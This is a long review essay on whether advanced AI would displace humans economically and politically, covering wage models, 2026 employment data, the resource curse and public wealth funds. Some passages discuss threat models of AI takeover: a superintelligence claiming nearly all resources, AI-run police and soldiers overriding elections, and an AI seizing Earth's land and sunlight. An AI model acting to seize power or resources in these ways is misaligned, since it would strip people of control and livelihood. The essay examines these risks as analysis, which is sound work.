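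- Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 points.
- Cheating for a year before the other state notices, then racing forever, is worth 4 + 9 = 13 points.
- Cheating and winning outright, so that the other state can never catch up, is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 points.

If cheating never wins outright, both states do far better by keeping the agreement. If it wins with probability *p*, a state gains by cheating when

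40*p* + 13(1 − *p*) > 30,

which means when *p* is more than about 63%. If cheating took five years to detect, the threshold would fall to about 44%.

Smarter AI could make the agreement more or less stable. Better monitoring would expose cheating sooner, while faster weapons research could raise the chance that a short period of cheating would win outright. Each state would also have to trust the other's estimate of *p*, because a government that expected its rival to cheat would have a reason to cheat first. Loyal diplomats would not remove this problem, since each would be loyal to a different side.

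Researchers could gather some evidence by giving AI negotiators of increasing ability the same disputes, with opportunities to cheat, and measuring how often they reach agreements and keep them. Tests with unequal negotiators would be especially useful, because real states are unlikely to get smarter at the same rate. Researchers could also test whether one AI can verify another without learning the secrets of the other AI's owner. If it can, Davidson's optimism about a small group of leaders would be much more convincing.

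History offers evidence for both sides. Roger asks why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so difficult. Duvenaud points to a world war, which everyone may see coming and may even make more likely by trying to prevent it. Neither example involves everyone suddenly getting much better advice.

Even if AI makes coordination easier, it may do so too late for humans. Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours, suggested that rivals could jointly build an AI that they could all inspect and that would enforce their agreement. Duvenaud agreed that coordination would probably improve, but expects human influence to decline over the same period, so machines might reach a stable agreement after people had lost their say in it. He compares people to monkeys living in a forest beside a growing city. A single city government that liked monkeys could protect the forest, but without one, whoever lived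 next to the last trees would have a strong reason to clear them.

### What "solved alignment" means

Part of the dispute comes from people using "solved" for different achievements.

| What people mean by "solved" | Would it prevent human displacement? |
|---|---|
| AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes without terrible mistakes | Kulveit thinks not; Davidson thinks it would largely prevent the loss of all human control |
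| Each AI faithfully serves one person | Greenblatt expects some humans to keep control; a co-author of Kulveit's thinks cooperation could still fail |
| AI works as an extension of its user | One of Mowshowitz's readers thinks it would |
| AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection | Kulveit agrees that it would |

Under the last meaning, solving alignment would prevent displacement almost by definition. An AI that reliably did what humanity would want on reflection would not let people lose control unless they would want that too. But Davidson and Kulveit still disagree after agreeing to use the first meaning, so the dispute is not only about words. They differ on how strong competition would be and how much control leaders have over their own institutions.

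The reader who favoured the third meaning was describing what some researchers call "corrigible" AI. Such a system would act as part of its user, like artificial legs, so users would become more capable themselves. Ordinary AI is more like a servant who carries the user around. The reader admitted that this is still a concept, far from a technical plan, and it would not by itself stop two enhanced users from fighting each other.

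Greenblatt's argument also assumes that AI systems will be aligned with individual users, which companies may not be trying to achieve. Kulveit doubts that current systems are aligned in this way, or that anyone seriously aims for it. A company's AI has to satisfy its developer and the law as well as the person using it. So even if Greenblatt is right about loyal AI representatives, most people may never have one.

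### Is handing over decisions bad?

Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in all three respects. Insisting on human decisions might then be like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. He would first want strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

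This seems right about many individual decisions. A patient who lets a better surgeon operate loses nothing important. But the patient can choose another surgeon next time, and would notice if the operation went badly. If people could no longer judge an AI's decisions or replace it, they would have to be right about its alignment the first time. Competition makes this harder, because companies and governments that wait for strong evidence of alignment might fall behind those that don't.

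Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, also worries less about humans being governed by a superintelligence than about their receiving only a tiny share of the available resources, with no way ever to get more. If humanity has a long future, he expects a superintelligence to govern it whether or not people succeed in aligning one. Even slightly kind AI might leave humans with so small a share. People might still live extremely well, since the AI would not want anything from them, as people do from farm animals, and so would have no reason to mistreat them.

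Nesov thinks the loss would still be enormous. He estimates that a civilization from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. With only a tiny fraction of these, humans and their descendants could never grow into minds as powerful as the AI systems around them, and their civilization would run out of resources sooner. He would rather delay superintelligence, perhaps for 1,000 years, than create a rival that would claim almost everything. But people alive today would then miss any cures or longer lives that superintelligence could have given them, so someone who cares mainly about those people might reasonably prefer a small but comfortable share now.

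One reader thought that Nesov's outcome depended on a very fragile balance, in which AI valued humans just enough not to let them go extinct but not enough to share real power with them. Another pointed out that humans often fail to protect other species and peoples even when doing so would take few resources. A third replied that people do spend something on preserving endangered species, and that a similar share of a superintelligence's resources would be enough to preserve humanity. Nesov conceded that an AI willing to devote very few resources to humans might let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

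## Whether human labour would still earn a living wage

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence partly because they lose their wages to AI, and Davidson mainly replies that people could live on other income. Some economists think wages might also survive, even if AI became better than people at every job. They rely on comparative advantage, the ability to make something while giving up less of other goods than another producer would.

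### Comparative advantage in one example

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 1,000 reports or make 100 garments, while a person can write one report or make half a garment. In the time each takes to make one garment, the AI could write ten reports, but the person could write only two. The person should therefore make garments. An hour of that work saves the AI 18 seconds, enough to write five more reports. If the person wrote a report instead, the AI would save less than four seconds.

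Those 18 seconds also limit the wage, because no employer would pay a person more for half a garment than it would cost to have an AI make it. If the AI's time costs $2 an hour, the person can earn at most one cent an hour. At $200 an hour, the limit is one dollar, and the AI's time would have to cost $2,000 an hour for the person to earn $10. The trade can benefit both sides at any of these prices, so comparative advantage guarantees that some work is worth paying the person to do, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage.

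Even the first guarantee assumes that hiring someone takes no time or effort. Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, points out that an AI might finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. If the AI in the example needed 20 seconds to give instructions and check the sewing, it could make the half-garment faster itself. A higher price for AI would not solve this, because it would also make the supervision more expensive. Newman adds that people's work may be worse as well as slower, and few patients would choose a human surgeon with a lower success rate.

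### Smith's case for scarce compute

The wage in the example depends on the price of an hour of AI, which the economics blogger Noah Smith thinks could stay high. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may one day do everything better than people, but still thinks that most people might have well-paid jobs. Unlike people, AI needs compute, and the supply of compute will always be limited. In one of Smith's examples, an AI could use some compute to produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor could produce only $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 if the AI used it for electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value, so the human should see the patient.

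This works only while there is engineering left to do. Once there is enough compute for all the $2,000 jobs, the next unit can be used to see patients, and the human doctor has to compete with it. Smith answers that more AI would make society richer, a richer society would want more from AI, and so the cost of diverting AI from its best uses would keep rising. He adds that if average income reached $10 million a year, rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut.

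When Smith republished the post in 2026, he complained that many readers had taken him to be promising good jobs. He had claimed only that people would keep well-paid work if something limited the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would do this, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too, and the owners of AI might bid up its price until others could not afford food. Smith thinks chips may be the tighter limit, since the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. He also favours laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy. Newman observes that once the argument relies on such laws, it depends more on politics than on economics.

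### Tabarrok's case from history

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) says that workers have received 50–60% of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800. He gives four reasons.

- Automation makes products cheaper, which leaves people with more money to spend on other things that workers make.
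- It encourages investment in tools, and better tools make each worker more productive.
- Some new machines replace old machines, not people, and the savings again raise demand for labour.
- New tasks appear. The printing press automated the copying of books, but demand for books grew so much that far more people became authors.

Tabarrok also argues that ordinary workers have already faced something like AGI. Over three centuries, population growth and better transport brought them into competition with many millions of cleverer people, yet their incomes rose. But those rivals were slow and expensive to produce. One of Tabarrok's readers estimated that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to raise a new human worker, and about 20 minutes to start up a new AI one. The labour share also held steady during a period when there were always important tasks that only people could do. This is good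 evidence that automation doesn't always hurt workers, but we can't infer from it what happens when those tasks run out.

A follow-up, *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025), argues that AI and people are not perfect substitutes. If they were, an AI that could do the work of ten programmers could also do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of worker can replace another, and it is infinite for perfect substitutes. It is just under 2 between more and less skilled people, and Tabarrok expects AI to differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

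A formula with an elasticity of exactly 2 shows why this could matter. Suppose that

output = (√*H* + √*M*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *H* is human work and *M* is AI work. If both equal 1, output is 4, and people earn 2, which is half of it. If *M* grows to 100, output is 121 and people earn 11. Their wages have risen more than fivefold, although their share of income has fallen to about 9%. Labour's share can therefore collapse while workers get richer.

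However, imperfect substitution in Tabarrok's sense is not enough for this result. In the garment example, the AI is 1,000 times as fast as the person at writing reports but only 200 times as fast at making garments, so the two are imperfect substitutes. The person still cannot earn more for an hour's work than the price of 18 seconds of AI. Wages rise in the formula because it treats human work as something AI can never fully replace at any price. In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht objects that pessimists reach their conclusion by assuming perfect substitution. But they need only the weaker assumption that AI can do every important job at a low enough cost.

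Tabarrok's other main argument is that people own the AI systems and will receive the profits, and he expects them to spend much of that money on things that other people make. For example, Google made research far cheaper, and its users spend the savings on restaurants and healthcare rather than on Google. Tabarrok admits that none of this is proof. His argument could fail if AI invented a product that humans couldn't make and that absorbed most of people's income, such as status goods in a virtual world.

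### The horse comparison

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of workers to the recent history of horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that, for a long time, new technology created more work for horses. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, which made transport cheaper and increased demand for it. Railways did destroy some jobs. Daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

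Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and eventually it could do nearly all of a horse's jobs. By 1960, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak.

Horses kept their comparative advantage even as tractors replaced them. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul a ton of goods five miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul a ton 50 miles. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough should have the horse plough one of them, because that frees the tractor to haul a ton another ten miles. But if the extra haulage earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without it. The horse's upkeep is in effect its subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a worker can stay alive. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but that did not save horses' jobs, perhaps because stables, vets and farmers' time had not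 become cheaper in the same way.

Dillon argues in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that comparative advantage determines who should do which job, not what anyone gets paid. The principle applies to the poorest people alive today, yet about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished.

Tabarrok thinks it matters that people, unlike horses, can learn new jobs, use new tools such as tractors, own the machines, and spend their income on things that people can make. Being able to use tools helps less if the tools work just as well by themselves, as a driverless tractor would. Ownership is a much bigger difference, but it protects people's incomes more than their wages. The comparison with horses applies to pay but not to population. Horse numbers fell because owners stopped breeding them, and nobody decides in that way how many people there should be.

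### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every job. He assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace any human work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too or its price rises without limit. His examples are growing food, producing energy and doing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

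AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work. If only people did one essential job, its output would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and it would soon be worth using compute to produce more of it. People may still do this work alongside AI. They may also keep some supplementary work, where there are already enough people that automating it would be a poor use of compute.

Wages then depend on how much compute a worker saves. For people with a given skill, let *C* be the compute needed to replace an hour of their work in whichever of their jobs takes the most compute to replace, and let *A* be the value of a unit of compute. In the long run, their hourly wage is

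*W* = *A* × *C*.

The garment maker's wage follows the same rule, where *C* is 0.005 hours of AI and *A* is the price of an hour of AI. Workers whose best option is supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than *A* × *C*, because otherwise an employer would save money by automating that work.

Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero. It cannot exceed the compute-equivalent of all human work divided by the sum of that and machine compute. As a rough comparison, Restrepo puts a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup>. On those figures, with eight billion people, compute would have to grow 80,000-fold to 8-million-fold before labour's maximum share fell to half. If compute doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because replacing a worker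 may take far less compute than imitating a whole brain.

Labour's share of income could be close to zero and wages could still be good, because total income could be enormous. Restrepo argues that the average wage would be at least as high as before AGI, although some individuals may earn less. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they could earn their old wages there. If the wider economy paid them less than that, moving them would increase total output, which is impossible if competitive markets already use everyone's work as productively as they can.

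The proof assumes that human skill and compute are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land, it would have to bid against an economy full of AI to get it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and payments to landowners would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, leaving workers who own no land worse off.

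His model also qualifies Smith's claim that demand keeps pushing up the price of AI. In the basic version, when compute is the main limit on automation, the value of a unit of compute falls towards a fixed level, and wages stop rising once they reach the limit set by that level. In a second version, AI can do scientific research, and better technology keeps making both compute and human work more productive. The formula then implies that wages would rise forever, though more slowly than output. Smith could be right about rising wages, even though labour's share would still tend to zero.

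How quickly wages change on the way to this future depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, wages change gradually, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate each job, employers replace workers as soon as a method appears, and wages fall suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with a particular skill could do. Even in the happier version, Restrepo thinks people would lose the sense that society depends on their work. He writes that with AGI "we would not be missed", whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

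### Objections to Restrepo's optimism

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, respond to Restrepo's chapter and are much less sure that workers would benefit. His proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation. Today's workers already have computers and other machines, so full automation might leave them worse off than they are now, even if better off than workers with no machines. In the past, wages have fallen when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks. Thompson and colleagues add that scarce materials such as rare earths might limit growth, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

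They also doubt that compute will keep growing as fast as the model requires. Annual improvements in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% between 1994 and 2003 to 4% between 2015 and 2018. Chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. AI has improved quickly since then, and the analysis covered only visual tasks, but it still illustrates that employers don't automate a job as soon as a machine can do it.

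### Barnett's forecast

Barnett (2025) is much more pessimistic about wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, he guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He treats AGI as a huge increase in the supply of labour. Extra workers add less and less to output when the things they need to work with don't increase too, as when more cooks share the same kitchen.

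A simple formula shows how far wages could fall. Let

output = *L*<sup>0.6</sup> × *F*<sup>0.4</sup>,

where *L* is all labour, human and AI, and *F* is everything else that production needs, such as land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is

wage = 0.6 × (*F*/*L*)<sup>0.4</sup>.

If *L* grows 100-fold and *F* does not grow, the wage falls to 100<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 16%, of its original level. Someone who earned $50,000 a year would then earn about $8,000, even though total output would have grown nearly 16-fold.

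Barnett thinks that in the near term the fixed factor could be ordinary equipment and infrastructure. The world's compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a vast project. But AI would also help to build railways and invent better technology. In the formula, technology that made everything about 6.3 times as productive would cancel out the fall in wages. Barnett finds it plausible that invention will keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives, which is why his 20-year figure is only 1 in 3.

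He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology cannot improve forever. Even at 1% a year, 30,000 years of growth would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy would remain limited, and AI labour would keep growing until adding more was no longer worth the upkeep. If all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because people would starve and the shortage of labour would push wages back up. If AI can do the same work, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI.

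That cost could be very low. A reader of Tabarrok's follow-up compared a person, who needs about 100 watts to stay alive, with an imagined AI that did better work on 10 watts. Over a day, 100 watts adds up to 2.4 kilowatt-hours, which as electricity would cost 24 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The garment maker in the first example, at one cent an hour, would earn only 10 cents in a ten-hour day, and food costs far more than electricity for the same energy.

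Barnett's forecast covers only wages, and he is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could have income from other sources. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise sharply while wages collapse.

### Would land and energy grow with AI?

Restrepo and Barnett reach different conclusions mainly because Barnett's argument depends on land and other fixed resources, which Restrepo's proof leaves out. The table uses the formula to show how much this matters. In every row, AI has increased the supply of labour 100-fold and technology has not changed.

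| Growth in land, energy and other inputs | Wage, compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| 10-fold | 40% |
| 100-fold | 100% |
| 1,000-fold | 251% |

Smith's position fits the same pattern. If AI is expensive because chips are hard to make, the high price protects human wages without raising food prices. If AI is expensive because energy is scarce, people may earn more dollars but have to pay more for heating and food. In the garment example, a rise in the price of AI from $2 to $200 an hour would raise the wage from one cent to a dollar. But if scarce energy had also made bread 100 times more expensive, the worker could buy no more bread than before.

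Nobody knows how fast these inputs could grow. Over a few decades, AI might build solar farms, mines and factories quickly enough for wages to rise, and governments could reserve some land and energy for people. Barnett's argument is much stronger over centuries than as a prediction about the next 20 years. The land and energy within reach are ultimately limited, but over 20 years the result depends on whether construction keeps pace with the growth of AI.

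Wages might also fall without any permanent shortage, if investors stopped buying equipment for human workers. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explores this in the discussion below the post, using a model in which investors can buy either tools for people or machines that need no people. Under standard assumptions, wages avoid falling only if the technology that helps human workers improves at least a third as fast as fully automated production. If automated production improved by 10% a year and the technology for human workers by 1.5%, wages would fall by about 2.7% a year and halve in about 25 years. Governments could slow the decline by supporting research into tools that make people more productive.

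### Work that people want a human to do

Some customers care whether a human does the work. Computers have long played chess better than any human, but people still pay to watch human players. Thompson and colleagues say that no amount of compute could replace athletes, for example, because human struggle is part of what spectators want to see. If they are right, Restrepo's first assumption fails for this kind of work, and his upper limit on wages doesn't apply to it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the broader possibility that a "relational sector" would keep its value.

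Restrepo is sceptical about how far this extends. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that matched the best therapists, knew them perfectly and never got tired. He suggests that few parents would refuse their child a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. Jobs in sport and live music seem safer than those in medicine or teaching, where people mostly want a good result.

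The demand would not have to be large to support high wages. If average income reached Smith's figure of $10 million a year and people spent only 1% of it on work by other people, there would be $100,000 a year for every person on Earth. But that money might go mostly to a few stars, as it does in sport. Dillon notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than they once kept for work, and no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. Customers would also need to know that a human had done the work, which might be difficult if robots came to look and sound like people.

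### Employment evidence in 2026

So far, AI has not caused a general loss of jobs. The most detailed American figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. Employment in this sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%.

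Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were mostly in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and base pay changed little.

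Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology companies or allow for higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the differences between occupations began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who examined an earlier version of the study, think it is a mistake to blame AI for young workers' difficulties.

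French data look similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending as well, and companies that used AI intensively had not shrunk noticeably compared with others. In Canada, employment grew between late 2022 and the end of 2025 both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. Growth was generally slower for younger workers, but also for less educated ones, whom one would not expect a technology for office work to affect most.

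These figures cannot yet settle the argument about wages. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, says that studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment because companies have not used it for long or very widely. More data of the same kind would not settle the argument either, because the theories disagree about an economy in which AI can do nearly everything, and several of them predict healthy employment until then. Barnett expects wages to hold up for years after AGI. In a formal model that Smith cites, wages stay high until machines take over the last few tasks, then fall abruptly. Similarly, there were more working horses than ever in 1901, before engines replaced them.

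Pay in occupations where AI can already do every task would be more informative. Restrepo's model predicts that wages there should move towards the cost of the compute that could replace the workers, whereas Tabarrok would expect people to find new tasks and keep earning more. Researchers could also track whether energy and land are becoming more expensive relative to wages, which would be an early sign of the shortage that Barnett fears and Smith wants governments to prevent.

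## Whether people who are no longer needed would keep their property and rights

If wages collapsed, people would have to live on something else, such as savings, shares, pensions or state payments. Davidson's case for optimism relies heavily on income of this kind. But shares are worth something only while courts enforce the owner's claim, and a pension lasts only while somebody pays it. So far, governments have needed most of the people whose claims they protect, as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. It is uncertain whether they would still protect people they did not need, and the answer could be quite different if an AI held power instead.

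### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that rulers who can live on revenue from AI will lose their main reason to look after everyone else. The process starts inside companies. When AI can do entry-level office work more cheaply than people, firms stop hiring junior staff. As it improves, they replace one layer of employees after another, until some firms may need no people at all.

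The effect on governments is much like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Most states today depend on taxes from a varied economy, so they collect more when people are productive. That gives them a reason to build schools and roads, run reliable courts and let information circulate. Once the state can tax AI companies instead, and use AI as soldiers and officials, it gets no return from educating a child.

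Drago and Laine accept that people would always want humans to do some jobs. Most parents, for example, would probably still prefer a human teacher. The problem, they argue, is who would pay for the school, since the parents would have no wages and the government would have no use for educated workers.

In their military example, bronze was scarce, so Bronze Age rulers could equip only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Autonomous weapons could reverse that change, because a small group could field an army without recruiting anyone.

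Drago and Laine do not think this outcome is inevitable. They suggest that if governments came to depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil, it would be a sign that the curse was beginning. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

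### Evidence from oil-rich states

The idea is modelled on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable oil or minerals to have poorer and less free populations than one would expect. The effect varies between countries. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had slightly over $8,000 a year of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were autocracies, and Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear that people might otherwise overthrow them.

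Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the political side of the resource curse on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's reliance on oil exports with its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's initial score. An increase of one standard deviation in oil reliance, a typical difference between countries, went with a score 0.49 points lower. Reliance as heavy as Kuwait's or Nigeria's went with a score about 1.5 points lower.

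Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments less money directly. The effect also seemed weaker in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people that had no oil before, the model predicted that a field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

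Oil-rich countries may be undemocratic for other reasons, such as their history. When Ross allowed for this by comparing each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used a similar method on records going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and freedom.

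Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, think both sides are partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry and began to collect the money. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence of a curse before this change but a pronounced curse after about 1980, even when they compared each country with itself over time. From then until 2002, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high.

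They also found a flaw in another of Haber and Menaldo's arguments. Most of the 53 resource-rich states in that study had become more democratic, but other countries had made much more progress over the same period.

One of the two is defending his own earlier theory, but the explanation is persuasive, because oil can free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government gets the money. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

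The evidence on oil falls well short of showing that AI revenue would turn a rich democracy into a dictatorship. It mostly concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, and oil did no visible harm in some countries, including the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. On the other hand, Norway still gets about 70% of its public revenue from sources other than oil and needs Norwegians to do most of its work. No democracy has yet depended on a resource that could also replace its workers, police and army. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, whereas AI would keep improving.

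The Gulf states suggest that people's rights don't depend only on whether their labour is needed. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, but citizens have far more rights and receive most of the benefits. Rulers there do more for people who belong to the nation and could threaten the regime than for people whose labour they depend on. This is encouraging for people whose labour is no longer needed, but it would help them less if they could no longer threaten their rulers. Drago and Laine expect AI to help governments spot opponents early, and expect cheap autonomous drones to make armed revolt much harder.

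### Can rights outlast need?

Many people already keep their rights after others stop needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments still pay them, and the law doesn't let anyone take a retired couple's house just because a young engineer could make better use of it. If laws, votes and ownership can protect pensioners, perhaps they could protect everyone.

Pensioners, however, live among people who are still needed. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire and partly because the pensioners include their own parents. In a fully automated economy, the money would come from the owners of AI, who might never need such payments themselves. Far more voters would demand support, but the government would need the cooperation of fewer people to provide it. Even today, pensions are not completely safe; Greece cut them repeatedly after its debt crisis began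 in 2009.

Votes protect people only if somebody carries out the result. A president who ignored a lost election today would need soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and the attempt would fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems did those jobs, the outcome would depend on whose instructions they followed. A system that obeyed the law could protect an election better than nervous human officials, while one that obeyed the president would leave nobody to refuse. The right to vote might therefore survive the loss of economic worth, but only if the people who lose an election do not control the AI systems that enforce the result.

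Property is protected in a different way, because powerful people own things too. A government that confiscated ordinary people's shares might alarm its wealthiest supporters. But rulers can often take one group's property without threatening everybody else's. Andersen and Ross describe how almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized the assets of foreign oil companies in the 1960s and 1970s. Those companies had contracts, technical skills and the backing of powerful governments. People with a few shares in an AI company would have much less to bargain with.

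Rights seem most likely to last if they are strong before new wealth arrives. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with already fairly high levels of democracy did not. When Norway found oil, it already had a stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and a critical press. A country would find it much harder to build these after its people had lost their leverage.

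### Public wealth funds, taxes and other proposals

Norway invests its oil money in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. If the fund paid out 3% of that each year, it could give everyone about $9,000 without touching the capital. A fund of the same size per person for 340 million Americans would need about $100 trillion, over three times what the United States now produces in a year. No government could save that much quickly, but one could take a stake in AI companies early and let the fund grow with them.

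A tax on AI companies could fund payments to people sooner. Giving every American $20,000 a year would cost $6.8 trillion, around 23% of a $30 trillion economy. Drago and Laine worry that a country that did this would fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI. That concern is serious at 23% of output, but if AI made the economy ten times larger, the same payments would take only 2.3% and the disadvantage would be small. The tax would therefore be hardest to afford in the early years, when people would still have the most power to demand it.

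Both measures would replace income without restoring the leverage that people used to get from work. Drago and Laine would rather preserve some of that leverage. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later give everyone AI systems that serve them individually. They also want better defences against AI-enabled attacks, because fear of such attacks could persuade countries to put all advanced AI under central control.

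| Proposal | What people would keep | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | A share of AI profits | Whoever controls the fund stops paying |
| Tax on AI companies | A regular income | Companies or foreign competition force the tax down |
| AI systems and shares that individuals own | An income, and some independence from the state | Owners sell them, or the state seizes them |
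| AI that assists workers | Wages and bargaining power | Better AI makes the workers unnecessary |
| Stronger courts and elections | The means to defend everything else | Leaders gain control of AI police and soldiers first |

Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi have huge sovereign wealth funds without democracy, and their rulers decide what happens to the money. Stronger courts and elections would do little for someone with no income, but they could make it much harder for a later government to cancel payments from a fund. The economic and political proposals are therefore more useful together, and the political ones probably have to come first.

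### The sunlight argument

Human rulers need air, food and a habitable planet, so they have selfish reasons to preserve them, and everyone else benefits. An AI in power might need none of them. Some optimists reply that a superintelligence would have no reason to bother with Earth because the solar system is so large.

In 2024, Yudkowsky answered them in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture its energy. Leaving a gap so that light still reached Earth would cost it about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune that the businessman Bernard Arnault then had is

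4.54 × 10<sup>−10</sup> × $170 billion ≈ $77.

The billionaire Bernard Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that does not mean he will send it to you. Similarly, a superintelligence with no interest in humans would have no reason to give up even a tiny amount of energy for them.

People might hope that comparative advantage would let them buy the sunlight with their work. Yudkowsky points out that the usual examples assume both partners will go on existing. When Europeans reached the Americas, they could have traded peacefully with the people who lived there, but the land was often worth more to them than its inhabitants' labour. An AI that cared only about its own goals would prefer trade to seizure only if

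gain from trade > value of people's land and light − cost of taking them.

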